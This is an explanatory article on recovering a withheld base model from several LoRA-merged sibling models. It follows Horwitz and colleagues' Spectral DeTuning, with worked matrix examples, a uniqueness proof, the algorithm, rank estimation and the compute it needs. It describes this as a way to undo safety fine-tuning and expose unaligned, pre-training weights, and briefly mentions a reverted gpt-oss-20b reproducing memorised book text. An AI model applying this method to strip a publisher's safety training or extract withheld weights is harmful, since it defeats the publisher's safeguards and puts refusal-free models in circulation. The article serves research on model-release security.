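# Recovering the original base model from LoRA-personalised image and language models

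## What is a LoRA-personalised model, and what does its publisher expect to stay hidden?

A LoRA-personalised model is an image or language model adapted to a narrower purpose, such as drawing one particular dog or answering in a company's house style, by adding a small correction to an existing model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is popular because the correction takes little memory to train and little space to store. Some publishers release only the customised model and keep the original, called the base model, private. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this precaution can fail. They computed the original weights of an image generator and a language model, to within a very small error, from a handful of customised versions of each.

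### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying a list of k numbers by a table with d rows and k columns, which gives a list of d numbers. The table is called a weight matrix, and its entries are called weights. A large model has hundreds of these matrices. Anyone who has the file containing them and knows how the layers fit together can run the model, study it or train it further.

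In pre-training, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them using an enormous general collection of text or captioned pictures. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customised version is a new file as large as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, one copy took 350 GB and a hundred customised copies would have needed about 35 TB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed their method in *LoRA* to avoid storing a full-size file for each version.

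"Base model" means the model before the fine-tuning in question. This is often the raw pre-trained model, but if a company trains a model for safety and then personalises it, the base model is the safety-trained one.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA leaves the base matrix W frozen and learns something to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number that the developer picks. The product BA, also written M, is the update. It has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry.

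The number r limits the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in it. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 5) gives a matrix with the rows (4, 5), (8, 10) and (12, 15), which has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of (4, 5). The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it. BA is a sum of r such matrices, so its rank cannot exceed r however long the training runs. The base matrix has no such limit, and its rank is typically as high as its size allows.

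*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains for each d × k matrix as r × (d + k), compared with d × k for full fine-tuning. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At r = 64, B and A have 262,144 entries each, so LoRA trains 524,288 values, about 3% of the full matrix. At r = 8, it trains 65,536, or 0.4%. The experiments in that paper use rank 8, and Horwitz and colleagues used rank 64 for Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. The customisations they collected for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, have rank 32.

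Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that a model can learn a new task through a low-rank change to its matrices, even though the matrices themselves are not low-rank. Their experiments support this fairly well. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, compared with a full rank of 12,288. Across the four language models they tested, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

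Developers start B at zero and A at random values, so BA is initially zero and every customised model begins as an exact copy of its base. They also multiply the update by a constant, α/r, which sets its strength. The constant does not change the rank, and we can fold it into B instead of writing it separately.

### What people personalise

For image models, "personalised" has had a fairly precise meaning since Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, taught text-to-image models to draw a specific subject from three to five casual photographs. For a dog, they captioned each photograph "a V dog", where V was a rare string of characters that had almost no meaning to the model. They then trained the model for about a thousand steps, which took about five minutes on a single data-centre chip. After that, a prompt containing the string could produce a picture of that dog in a bucket or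 in front of the Acropolis. Training on so few pictures also made the model begin to forget how to draw other dogs, so Ruiz and colleagues mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the model had generated before this training.

The original DreamBooth retrained all the layers. LoRA achieves similar results with a small update, and people use it for styles as readily as for subjects. The fifteen customisations that Horwitz and colleagues took from CivitAI, a public marketplace for customised models, include ones for pastry, lava, bodies of transparent glass and "Christmas critters".

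"Personalised" has a looser meaning for language models. A publisher may want a model to use a certain tone, be competent in some trade, give answers that suit a group of users, or refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of models, has many examples built on gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. jun47's *gpt-oss-20b-trading* is a version for stock-trading policy, and dzdave's *gpt-oss-20b-commit (MLX, MXFP4)* writes the short notes programmers attach to code changes.

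Developers can also use LoRA to add safety behaviour, such as a reluctance to explain bomb-making. Horwitz and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B with LoRA on sample conversations, then ran a second LoRA stage using direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. Safety training with LoRA, like personalisation, adds a low-rank matrix to W, and anyone who can subtract that matrix recovers the earlier model.

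### Three forms of release

How much an outsider learns depends on what the publisher hands over.

The smallest release is the adapter alone, a file containing the factors B and A. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents the company's software library for LoRA and similar methods, this file contains none of the base model's weights, and a user also needs the original model to load it. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* gives the size of one adapter as about 6 MB, compared with about 700 MB for its base, a small language model. jun47's trading adapter is 15.9 MB, for a model of some 20 billion weights. Another contributor, maxanatsko, states in *DAX Fine-Tuned GPT-OSS 20B* that the download is not a merged model and includes no base weights. Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, also lets customers download an adapter, with a second small file that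 identifies its base model.

An outsider who has only the adapter knows M exactly but knows nothing about W. If the base model is public, its weights are not secret, because the outsider can download both the base and the adapter. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a single command that turns the adapter off and runs the base model without it.

A publisher can also add BA to W and release the sum, which is called a merged model. It is as large as the base but needs no second file, and Hu and colleagues point out that it runs as fast as any fully fine-tuned model because there is no extra step to compute. Hugging Face's documentation suggests merging when the people who will load the model have no access to the base, as is the case when a publisher withholds it. The outsider then has every entry of every W′ and can run the model, but does not have W or BA separately.

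("Merging" has another meaning in the literature, namely combining several fine-tuned models into one that does all their tasks. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) is about preventing that: in its experiments a protected adapter goes into a mixture with seven others, and the aim is for the mixture to perform badly. It is a different problem from hiding a base.)

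Finally, the publisher can keep the weights on a server and let users send prompts and see only the outputs. The server may well hold one base model and swap adapters in and out for different customers, as Hu and colleagues proposed. Researchers have found ways to copy models by querying them many times, but the attack by Horwitz and colleagues takes weight files as input, so it can't be used on a model that never leaves the server.

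### Why withhold the base, and why merging looked safe

Horwitz and colleagues stress safety as the reason to keep the base model hidden. A pre-trained language model has not been trained in what to refuse and may give instructions for building a bomb, so developers usually publish only the version they have aligned, that is, trained to follow human preferences and values. Developers also have a commercial reason, since the base is the expensive part to produce and a competitor who obtained it could build rival products on it without paying for the pre-training.

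Training data can be a third reason. A publisher may have trained the base model on text it is not licensed to redistribute, and language models memorise some of their training text. VentureBeat (2025) reported that a researcher returned gpt-oss-20b to something like its pre-trained state, and that the resulting model reproduced passages word for word from three of the six book excerpts he tried. Fine-tuning can make such text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

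Merging seemed to protect all of this because a sum alone does not determine its two terms. Suppose an outsider has a single merged model and even knows the rank r. For each matrix, they know that W′ = W + M, where M has rank at most r. But for any other matrix N of rank at most r, W′ − N is an equally good candidate for the base. There are infinitely many such N, and knowing that the update has low rank does not help choose among them, because nothing comparable is known about W.

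The protection depends on what the outsider has, though. Anyone with the adapter can subtract BA from a merged matrix to recover W, which Hu and colleagues describe as a routine step before adding the update for another task. So a publisher who releases a merged model and, somewhere else, the adapter that went into it has also released the base, apart from rounding error. Hugging Face's documentation warns that users cannot unmerge the weights after merging, but this applies to software that no longer has the two factors and doesn't establish what someone could compute.

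Horwitz and colleagues write that current practice "implicitly" assumes that W and BA cannot be recovered from W′, and they quote no publisher who has put this assumption in writing. The assumption looks correct for a single merged model, but it fails when there are several siblings, which are merged models that different people or training runs have made from the same base, because siblings share W but have different updates.

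### The attack setting

In the task Horwitz and colleagues define, the attacker has the weights of n merged models and assumes that they all come from one base. The attacker does not have the base, the adapters or any of the training data. The attack uses only the weight files and does not need to run the models.

Suppose fine-tuning changed m of the model's matrices. Write Wⱼ for the true base matrix in position j and Wⱼ* for the attacker's estimate. The attack succeeds with precision ε if

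‖W₁ − W₁*‖ + ‖W₂ − W₂*‖ + … + ‖Wₘ − Wₘ*‖ < ε

where the double bars measure the size of the difference between two matrices. No term in the sum can be negative, so a small total means that every single matrix is close to the original. An excellent result on most layers cannot make up for a failure on one. The definition leaves out the layers that fine-tuning did not touch, and rightly so: those are identical in all the siblings, and the attacker can read them straight from any of the files.

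This standard is demanding, and an attacker cannot check directly whether it has been met because they have no copy of the base model to compare with. The researchers could check because they chose public base models.

### Recovering weights and reversing behaviour

Most earlier attacks on fine-tuned models targeted behaviour. A cleverly worded prompt may get a forbidden answer out of an aligned model, and further training may wear away its refusals. Either can make a model act like its base in some respects, but neither recovers the base's weights. Jack Morris of Cornell Tech and Meta, who made the altered gpt-oss-20b, told critics that he had recovered the base model's "distribution" (the probabilities with which it produces text) with some error. He did not claim to have recovered its weights. Traces of the later training also remained. VentureBeat noted that the model sometimes still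 replied like a polite chatbot when a prompt had the form of a conversation with an assistant.

Behavioural reversal needs only one model, and when done by prompting it can work on a hosted one. It can succeed partially, and testers can judge it only on the prompts they think to try. Weight recovery needs several models, each made by merging a different LoRA into the same base, but it recovers more. Someone who has the base's weights to high precision also has its behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has tested for. Reproducing the base's behaviour does not necessarily recover its weights, because two networks with quite different weights can produce much the same text.

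## Why do several customised models give away the base they share?

Siblings can be used to recover their base because they all share exactly the same W. Subtracting one sibling from another removes W and leaves only the difference between two low-rank updates. Two siblings narrow down the possible bases a great deal but leave more than one, while three are enough to determine the base if their updates do not overlap.

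Horwitz and colleagues rely on this structure but do not prove that three siblings are enough. The proof below is original, uses elementary linear algebra, and assumes that no numbers are rounded. A closely related theorem from a paper on a different problem follows the proof.

For example, let W be a 3×3 base matrix with arbitrary entries. Model 1 adds 3 to the first diagonal entry, model 2 adds 3 to the second, and model 3 adds 3 to the third. Each update has a single non-zero entry, so its rank is 1. The attacker sees the three resulting matrices and knows that each update has rank 1, but not where the changes are or how large they are.

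### One merged model

A single merged model has one possible base for every matrix of rank r or less that LoRA could have added. A d × k matrix of rank r has r(d + k − r) values that can vary freely. This is slightly fewer than the number LoRA trains, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of rank 64 has 520,192 free values.

### Two siblings

With two siblings, the base cancels:

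W′₁ − W′₂ = (W + M₁) − (W + M₂) = M₁ − M₂

If two models share a base, subtracting one's weight matrix from the other's cancels the base and leaves the difference between their LoRA updates. Each update has rank at most r, and the rank of a difference is at most the sum of the ranks, so this difference has rank at most 2r. For 4096 × 4096 matrices with rank-64 updates, that is at most 128, whereas two matrices from unrelated models would normally differ by a matrix of rank 4096.

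This lets an attacker check that the models share a base. Horwitz and colleagues added a customised version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The difference between the added model and each of the others had full rank, while the differences among the others had low rank, so the added model was easy to find and remove.

However, the attacker needs M₁ itself to recover the base, and knowing M₁ − M₂ is not enough. Suppose we can add a matrix X to both updates without raising either rank above r. Their difference stays the same, and W − X fits the two siblings as well as W does.

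In the example, suppose the attacker guesses a base that is correct everywhere except in row 2, column 1, where it is too high by some amount t. Model 1's update would then have the rows (3, 0, 0), (−t, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Only its first column is non-zero, so it has rank 1. Model 2's update would have the rows (0, 0, 0), (−t, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which also has rank 1. Both updates are acceptable whatever t is, so the base's entry in row 2, column 1 could be any number.

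Two siblings still reveal most of the base, and the reason involves column spaces. A matrix's column space is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling its columns and adding them up. The column space of a rank-1 matrix is a line through the origin, that of a rank-2 matrix is a plane, and that of a rank-r matrix has r dimensions. When a matrix multiplies any input, the output lies in the matrix's column space.

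If the column spaces of the two updates have only the zero vector in common, the siblings agree with the base on every input where they agree with each other. For such an input x, M₁x = M₂x, and this vector lies in both column spaces, so it must be zero and W′₁x = Wx. For 4096 × 4096 matrices and rank-64 updates, this covers 3,968 of the 4,096 input dimensions. The same reasoning applied to rows confines the uncertainty to a block of 128 × 128 values, in suitable coordinates. The rank limits halve the freedom in that block, leaving 2r², or 8,192, free values, compared with 520,192 for a single model.

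In the 3 × 3 example, the third row and third column of the base are already certain, so only the four entries in the top left corner are in doubt.

Two siblings are not enough to determine the base, even though they supply more numbers than there are unknowns. Two 4096 × 4096 siblings supply about 33.6 million numbers, while the base and two rank-64 updates together have only about 17.8 million free values. Most of those numbers only confirm that the difference between the siblings has low rank, and none can be used to divide that difference between the two updates.

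### Three siblings

Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the column spaces of M₁, M₂ and M₃. The proof assumes that the updates are in general position, meaning that no non-zero vector in one of these spaces is a combination of vectors from the other two, and that the same holds for the row spaces. This is possible only if 3r is no larger than either dimension of the matrix. For rank 64, 3r is 192, well below the dimensions of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Updates with random directions would be in general position with probability 1.

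The attacker can compute W′₁ − W′₂, and each column of this difference is a vector from C₁ minus a vector from C₂. The rows of the two updates are independent, so nothing cancels, and the column space of the difference is the whole of C₁ + C₂, the set of all sums of a vector from each. This space has 2r dimensions. Likewise, the attacker can compute W′₁ − W′₃, whose column space is C₁ + C₃.

The spaces C₁ + C₂ and C₁ + C₃ share exactly the vectors in C₁. If a vector v belongs to both, then v = a + b and v = a′ + c, where a and a′ come from C₁, b from C₂ and c from C₃. Rearranging gives b = (a′ − a) + c, which makes b a combination of vectors from C₁ and C₃. General position rules this out unless b is zero, so v = a and v lies in C₁. For rank-1 updates, the two spaces are planes through the origin that cross in the line C₁.

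It remains to show that no other base fits. Suppose someone proposes a base W* that leaves updates N₁, N₂ and N₃, each with rank at most r:

1. W* cancels just as W does, so N₁ − N₂ = M₁ − M₂. The column spaces of N₁ and N₂ together must therefore cover the 2r dimensions of C₁ + C₂. They have at most 2r dimensions between them, so they have none to spare, and every column of N₁ lies in C₁ + C₂.
2. Comparing models 1 and 3 in the same way puts every column of N₁ in C₁ + C₃ as well. The columns of N₁ therefore lie in C₁.
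3. The same argument with the models relabelled puts the columns of N₂ in C₂.
4. The error in the proposed base is W* − W = M₁ − N₁, so its columns lie in C₁. It is also equal to M₂ − N₂, so its columns lie in C₂. C₁ and C₂ share only the zero vector, so every column of the error is zero and W* = W.

In the example, the third model removes the ambiguity that the first two left. If the proposed base is too high by t in row 2, column 1, the update for model 3 must have the rows (0, 0, 0), (−t, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). This matrix has rank 2 unless t is zero.

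The argument also gives a way to calculate the base. M₁ changes nothing in the directions at right angles to C₁, so the attacker can copy that part of W from model 1, then copy the part at right angles to C₂ from model 2. Together they determine all of W. In the 3 × 3 case, model 1 has the correct second and third rows and model 2 has the correct first row. The attacker needs model 3 only to find out which row each model changed. Horwitz and colleagues use an iterative method instead of solving for the base directly.

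Uniqueness also lets an attacker check the recovered base without having a copy of the original. If three siblings are in general position, an exact fit at the right rank shows that the base is correct. Two siblings are not enough for this check, because infinitely many wrong bases also fit them exactly.

The attacker needs the correct rank. If they allow updates of rank r + 1 when the true rank is r, shifting the true base by any rank-1 matrix gives another base that satisfies the limit. The attacker can work out the ranks from three siblings. Suppose the differences between three models have ranks 40, 72 and 96. If each of these is the sum of two update ranks, the updates must have ranks 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues extend this to any number of siblings by finding the smallest ranks that could account for all the pairwise differences. This gave the correct ranks for all of the hundreds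 of model combinations they tested.

### The closest published theorem

In *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (2024), later published at NeurIPS as *Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (2025), Block, Srinivasan and colleagues tried to train a model that would adapt well to new tasks. In their simplified setting, each task has its own matrix, the sum of a common matrix and a low-rank update. They assume unlimited data for each task, which amounts to knowing each task's matrix exactly, just as an attacker knows each W′. Their method then searches for a common matrix and a set of updates that reproduce all the task matrices. This is the same problem as weight recovery, although for them finding the common matrix is the purpose of the training.

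Block and colleagues prove that with three or more tasks, any perfect fit must consist of the true common matrix and the true updates. With two tasks, there can be infinitely many solutions. Like the proof above, theirs finds the column space of one update from the overlap of two larger spaces. Three tasks are enough whatever the size of the matrices or the rank r of the updates. Block and colleagues call this surprising, since most earlier theory on learning several tasks together requires the number of tasks to exceed the rank. They also show that, for any number of tasks, the common matrix in a perfect fit differs from the true one by a matrix of rank at most 2r.

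Their theorem does not apply directly to merged LoRA models because it covers only symmetric updates of the form UUᵀ, which are built from a single matrix U. A LoRA update BA has two separate factors and often isn't square, but the proof above does not rely on symmetry.

Two siblings are not enough to determine the base, even if the updates are symmetric. In the 3 × 3 example, the update in model 1 could instead have the rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the update in model 2 could have the rows (1, 2, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Both have the form UUᵀ and rank 1. Their difference is the same as the difference between the original updates, so they fit the two siblings perfectly with the wrong base.

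Block and colleagues also prove that the simpler method of averaging the models does not recover the common matrix. The average is W plus an error, which is the average of the updates. If the updates are independent, this error has rank r times the number of models, so adding models raises its rank, although the error may shrink if the updates partly cancel.

### When updates overlap

The assumption that the updates are in general position can fail. Suppose every update contains the same part S, for example because the publisher trained the model a little further before making the separate versions. Subtracting one sibling from another then removes S along with W. The attacker can at best recover W + S, the siblings' common ancestor. Separating W from S is as hard as it would be with a single merged model, and adding more siblings that contain S does not help.

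The updates don't need to share a whole part for this to happen. Suppose that in the 3 × 3 example each model adds 3 to a different entry in the first row. The updates are all different, but their column spaces are the same line. The attacker can replace the first row of the base with any three numbers, and each update will still have at most one non-zero row, so its rank will be at most 1. Any number of siblings could differ in that row without revealing what was there originally. A publisher could create such an overlap deliberately, as a defence.

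Shi, Fattahi and Al Kontar (2024), in *Triple Component Matrix Factorization*, give a way to measure how far a set of models is from this situation. They separate data from several sources, such as videos or medical measurements, into what the sources share, what is unique to each, and occasional large errors. If the unique parts all have the same column space, they are effectively shared, and no method can tell them apart from the truly shared part. Shi and colleagues therefore require the unique parts to be "misaligned". For each source, they take the matrix that projects vectors onto the column space of its unique part, and they average these matrices. The largest eigenvalue of the average is the most it can stretch any vector, and it must be at most 1 − θ for some positive θ. If that eigenvalue is 1, so that θ can only be zero, some direction lies in the column space of every unique part.

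When two sources each have one unique direction, θ is the squared sine of half the angle between those directions. It is 0.5 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and less than 0.01 at 10 degrees.

Their conditions do not carry over exactly to LoRA. In their model, the shared part has low rank, and its columns are orthogonal to those of the unique parts. It can vary from source to source as long as its column space stays the same. A base model's matrix normally has full rank and is identical in every sibling, which is why subtraction removes it. Also, θ is positive as long as no direction belongs to all the unique parts, whereas the three-sibling proof requires the updates to be fully independent. But the failure they describe is the same, and θ measures how close a set of models is to it.

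Real siblings may well have similar updates. Horwitz and colleagues trained each of their Mistral siblings on a random 80% of the same dataset. On average, any two shared 80% of their training examples, so their updates could easily have pointed in similar directions. Customised image models for pastry, lava and glass bodies probably have less in common, although different training data does not guarantee independent updates.

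### Why an algorithm may need more than three

The proof requires exact numbers, but computers round them. When a publisher adds BA to W and stores the result in a 16-bit format, rounding changes each entry slightly, and these small errors have no low-rank pattern. The difference between two real siblings therefore has full rank in the strict sense. Horwitz and colleagues handle this by computing the singular values of the difference, which measure its strength in each independent direction, and counting only those that come before a sharp drop.

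Rounding error matters more when the updates nearly overlap. In exact arithmetic, two directions separated by even a tiny angle are independent, so the proof still holds. In practice, a wrong base might require updates that exceed the rank limit by less than the rounding error, and the attacker could not rule that base out. More sibling models help if their updates point in new directions, because the wrong base then has to fit them too.

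Even when the numbers are exact and only one solution exists, the attacker still has to find it. Block and colleagues show that for two tasks, a search that reaches a point where no small change could improve the fit, judged by slope and curvature, has found a perfect fit, though perhaps not the true common matrix. For three or more tasks the perfect fit is unique, but they could make a search get stuck at an imperfect one by choosing the updates adversarially. This almost never happened in their other simulations, where ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, was enough. With 10 × 10 matrices, rank-1 updates and noisy data, using three tasks instead of two improved performance on a new task, and using more than three made no further difference.

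The base is harder to recover when the updates have a higher rank. Horwitz and colleagues tested this on ViT, an image classifier, by varying the rank while keeping the number of siblings fixed. They measured recovery with the W-Error, the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error, averaged over all layers, so lower is better. In one set of runs with five siblings, the W-Error rose from −15.6 at rank 8 to −4.8 at rank 32, and in a second set it rose from −15.8 to −9.6. ViT's matrices are 768 × 768 and three rank-32 updates need only 96 dimensions, so the matrices were more than large enough to allow a unique solution. The results at rank 32 suggest that the algorithm failed to find it in many layers.

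Horwitz and colleagues used between five and twelve siblings in their main experiments, and they expect later methods to need fewer by adding constraints. Such constraints could in principle bring the number below three, because two siblings leave the base ambiguous when the attacker knows only the rank of the updates. For instance, an attacker who also knew which entries the updates had changed could solve the 3 × 3 example with two models.

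## How does the recovery algorithm work?

Spectral DeTuning, an algorithm designed by Horwitz and colleagues, starts from a rough estimate of the base model and improves it in rounds. In each round, it calculates the update each sibling would need if the estimate were correct, subtracts those updates from the siblings, and averages the results to get a new estimate. It does this separately for each weight matrix.

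### What the algorithm minimises

Given n siblings, W′₁ to W′ₙ, the algorithm looks for one matrix W and n updates, M₁ to Mₙ, that make this sum as small as possible:

‖W′₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + ‖W′₂ − (W + M₂)‖² + … + ‖W′ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖²

Each update Mᵢ can have rank at most r. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, so each term measures how far W + Mᵢ is from the sibling it should reproduce, and the total is called the loss. The true base and the true updates make the loss zero, and no other base does if there are at least three siblings in general position.

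Without the rank limit, any matrix could serve as W, because the updates could make up the difference. The limit also makes the problem non-convex, and so hard to solve. The average of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2, so a straight line between two permitted answers may pass through matrices that exceed the limit. In a non-convex problem, a search that only takes steps that reduce the error may stop before reaching the smallest possible error.

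Horwitz and colleagues' algorithm alternates between solving for the base model's weights, W, and the LoRA updates, a standard technique known as coordinate descent. Each step holds one fixed and uses an exact formula to find the best value of the other.

### The steps

1. **Start.** The first estimate of the base, W*, is the average of all the siblings. Its error is the average of their updates.
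2. **M-step.** Subtract W* from each sibling and keep only the r strongest components of the difference. These become the estimate of that sibling's update.
3. **W-step.** Subtract each estimated update from its sibling and average the n results. The average is the new W*.
4. **Repeat** the M-step and the W-step for a set number of rounds.

The M-step uses the singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a sum of orthogonal rank-1 matrices, each with a strength called its singular value. Adding only the r strongest gives the closest matrix of rank r, as measured by squared differences. The W-step uses the simpler fact that the mean of a list of numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them.

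Neither step can raise the loss, because each finds the best solution for the part it changes. The basic version can be written in eight lines of Python.

### The 3 × 3 example

In the earlier example, three models share a 3 × 3 base, and each adds 3 to a different diagonal entry. Averaging them gives the correct base except on the diagonal, where every entry is too high by 1.

In the first M-step, the algorithm subtracts this average from model 1. The difference has 2, −1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The strongest component is the 2, so the algorithm estimates model 1's update as a change of 2 in the first entry, when the true change is 3.

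The W-step subtracts that 2 from the first diagonal entry of model 1, which leaves the entry too high by 1 and the rest of the matrix correct. Models 2 and 3 likewise give matrices that are too high by 1 in the second and third diagonal entries, respectively. Averaging the three matrices leaves an error of 1/3 in each diagonal entry.

The next M-step gives differences of 8/3, −1/3 and −1/3 for model 1, and the same calculation reduces the error to 1/9. The error continues to shrink threefold in every round, and 17 rounds after starting from the average, it is below one part in a hundred million.

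Errors off the diagonal shrink more slowly. Suppose the estimate is correct except in row 2, column 1, where it is too high by a small amount t. In the uniqueness argument, two siblings were not enough to rule out this error. For models 1 and 2, the difference from the estimate still has rank 1, so the M-step keeps all of it, and subtracting it gives the same wrong estimate again. For model 3, the difference has rank 2. The M-step keeps only the 3, and subtracting it from model 3 gives the correct base. Averaging the two wrong values and the correct one leaves an error of 2t/3.

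If we extend the example to n models, each changing its own diagonal entry of an n × n matrix, each round multiplies this error by 2/n. The error falls to 40% of its previous size with five models and to about 17% with twelve. Extra models can therefore speed up the recovery even when three are enough to determine the base. Real updates overlap, which makes the error shrink more slowly.

### Two siblings

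With two siblings, the algorithm stays at its starting point. The average lies exactly halfway between them, so the two differences are opposites:

W′₁ − W* = (W′₁ − W′₂)/2 and W′₂ − W* = −(W′₁ − W′₂)/2

A matrix and its negative have the same singular values and directions, so if the M-step keeps T for model 1, it keeps −T for model 2. When the W-step then averages W′₁ − T and W′₂ + T, the T terms cancel, and the new estimate is the same average as before.

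For instance, let model 1 add 4 to the first diagonal entry and model 2 add 2 to the second. The average is too high by 2 and 1. The differences are (2, −1) for model 1 and (−2, 1) for model 2, and the M-step keeps the 2 and the −2. Subtracting them leaves model 1 too high by 2 and 0, and model 2 too high by 2 and 2. Their average is again too high by 2 and 1. (If both models add 3, the two components are equally strong and the outcome depends on how the software breaks the tie.)

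The loss never reaches zero in this example, although infinitely many bases would fit both siblings perfectly. On a computer, rounding errors may break the symmetry and let the estimate drift towards one of those bases, but nothing would steer it towards the true one.

### Starting with a low rank

The basic algorithm generally works well, but Horwitz and colleagues found in experiments that it could converge slowly and inaccurately when the updates had a high rank. They do not prove why this happens, but a slightly larger example suggests one reason.

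For example, three models could share a 6 × 6 base matrix, each with a rank-2 update. Model 1 adds 15 and 6 to the first two diagonal entries, model 2 adds 9 and 6 to the next two, and model 3 adds 9 and 6 to the last two. These updates are in general position, so only one base matrix is consistent with all three models.

Subtracting the average from model 2 leaves 6 and 4 in model 2's own entries. It also leaves −5 in the first entry, because the average includes a third of model 1's large change. The M-step keeps the two strongest components, 6 and −5, as model 2's update and leaves out the genuine 4. The same happens with model 3. Subtracting the estimated updates then leaves all three models with an error of 5 in the first entry, so averaging them cannot reduce it.

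If the algorithm starts at rank 1, it keeps only the strongest component for each model, which in all three cases is part of that model's update. The errors from the large changes disappear. When the algorithm then moves to rank 2, the strongest leftover from another model has a strength of only 2, so the M-step correctly picks the component of strength 4.

| Error in diagonal entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
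|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting average | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank 2 from the start, after many rounds | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rank 1 only, after many rounds | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rank 1 followed by rank 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In exact arithmetic, the run in the second row stays stuck forever. In practice, small errors off the diagonal would grow and might push the run away from that point after many wasted rounds.

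Horwitz and colleagues add a rank scheduler for this reason. They adapted it from a routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, that lowers the learning rate when training stops improving. The scheduler starts every update at rank 1 and doubles the rank when the loss has gone 15 steps without improving. Reaching Mistral-7B's true rank of 64 takes six doublings. Halfway through the run, the scheduler moves to the final rank even if the loss is still falling, which leaves at least half the steps for fitting the complete updates. When siblings have different ranks, each gets its own scheduler.

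### What the attacker works out first

Before running the algorithm, the attacker needs to know which matrices fine-tuning changed, which models share a base, and what rank each update has. The attacker can work out all three by comparing the fine-tuned models.

Matrices that are identical in every sibling don't need to be recovered. Fine-tuning changed 24 matrices in ViT, 264 in Stable Diffusion and 128 in Mistral. All 128 in Mistral are in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

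For the matrices that vary, the attacker subtracts the siblings from one another in pairs. A full-rank difference shows that one of the two models comes from another base, like the Stable Diffusion 1.4 model in the earlier test. The attacker removes that model because no low-rank update can account for the difference between two unrelated bases, and roughly 1/n of that difference would otherwise remain in the estimate averaged over n models.

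The same subtractions give the ranks of the updates. Each pair of siblings sets a lower limit on the sum of two ranks, so 15 siblings give 105 limits for 15 unknowns. Horwitz and colleagues look for the ranks rᵢ with the smallest total that satisfy

rᵢ + rⱼ ≥ rank(W′ᵢ − W′ⱼ) for every pair, and rᵢ ≥ 1 for every sibling.

This is a linear programming problem, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the limits on it are weighted sums, and standard software can solve such problems. In the earlier example, where three differences had ranks 40, 72 and 96, adding the inequalities shows that twice the total must be at least 208. The total is therefore at least 104, and only the ranks 8, 32 and 64 achieve it. Two siblings would not be enough, because if their difference had rank 96, the method could not distinguish ranks of 32 and 64 from 48 and 48, or from any other pair with the same sum.

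Because of rounding, Horwitz and colleagues estimate the rank of each difference by counting the singular values before the sharp drop, a method borrowed from an earlier attack on commercial language models. They describe the whole procedure as a heuristic, and it depends on the updates being largely independent. If two updates overlap, the rank of their difference can be lower than the sum of their ranks, and the estimated ranks may be too small.

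### Data, time and hardware

The attack needs only the weight files, so it doesn't compute gradients through the network, which takes most of the computation in ordinary training. It recovers each matrix independently, so an attacker can divide the matrices among as many machines as are available.

Horwitz and colleagues state in an appendix that they ran 300 steps for the image models and 1,000 for Mistral, although their table of settings lists 200 for the image models. They give the time to recover Mistral-7B as under five minutes on a cluster of RTX 2080s, a desktop graphics card from 2018, but don't give the size of the cluster. In the notes to their code, they say that one card can recover a single layer of a large model in under five minutes, and that the time for the whole model depends on the number of machines.

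At that rate, recovering all 128 Mistral matrices in five minutes could take up to 128 GPUs. A single GPU processing them one at a time would need less than 11 hours, which is still little compute compared with training a language model. Recovering ViT takes a few minutes on one desktop GPU or an ordinary computer's CPU.

The algorithm also needs little memory. A 4096 × 4096 matrix in 32-bit format takes up about 67 MB, so the corresponding matrices from twelve siblings need about 0.8 GB. Storing the siblings takes more space. The documentation for *LoWRA Bench*, the dataset that Horwitz and colleagues built for testing recovery methods, estimates that one set of 15 Mistral siblings would occupy about 100 GB in merged form. The dataset instead stores each base matrix once alongside the separate LoRA factors, which reduces the size to about 8 GB.

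The code for the published tests creates the siblings itself instead of using merged models that somebody had already released. It converts the base and the LoRA factors to 32-bit numbers, multiplies the factors, applies the scaling constant and adds the result to the base. The recovery algorithm receives only these sums, and the documentation warns users to check that they have not accidentally passed it the base itself. A publisher who stores merged models in a 16-bit format would introduce more rounding than this procedure does.

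### How an attacker can tell whether it is working

An attacker without the original model cannot measure the error in the recovered base, but can calculate the loss after every round. Horwitz and colleagues compared the two over 200 rounds on Stable Diffusion and found that the loss closely tracked the error. The logarithm of the loss had a correlation of 0.994 with the W-Error, a logarithmic measure of the error.

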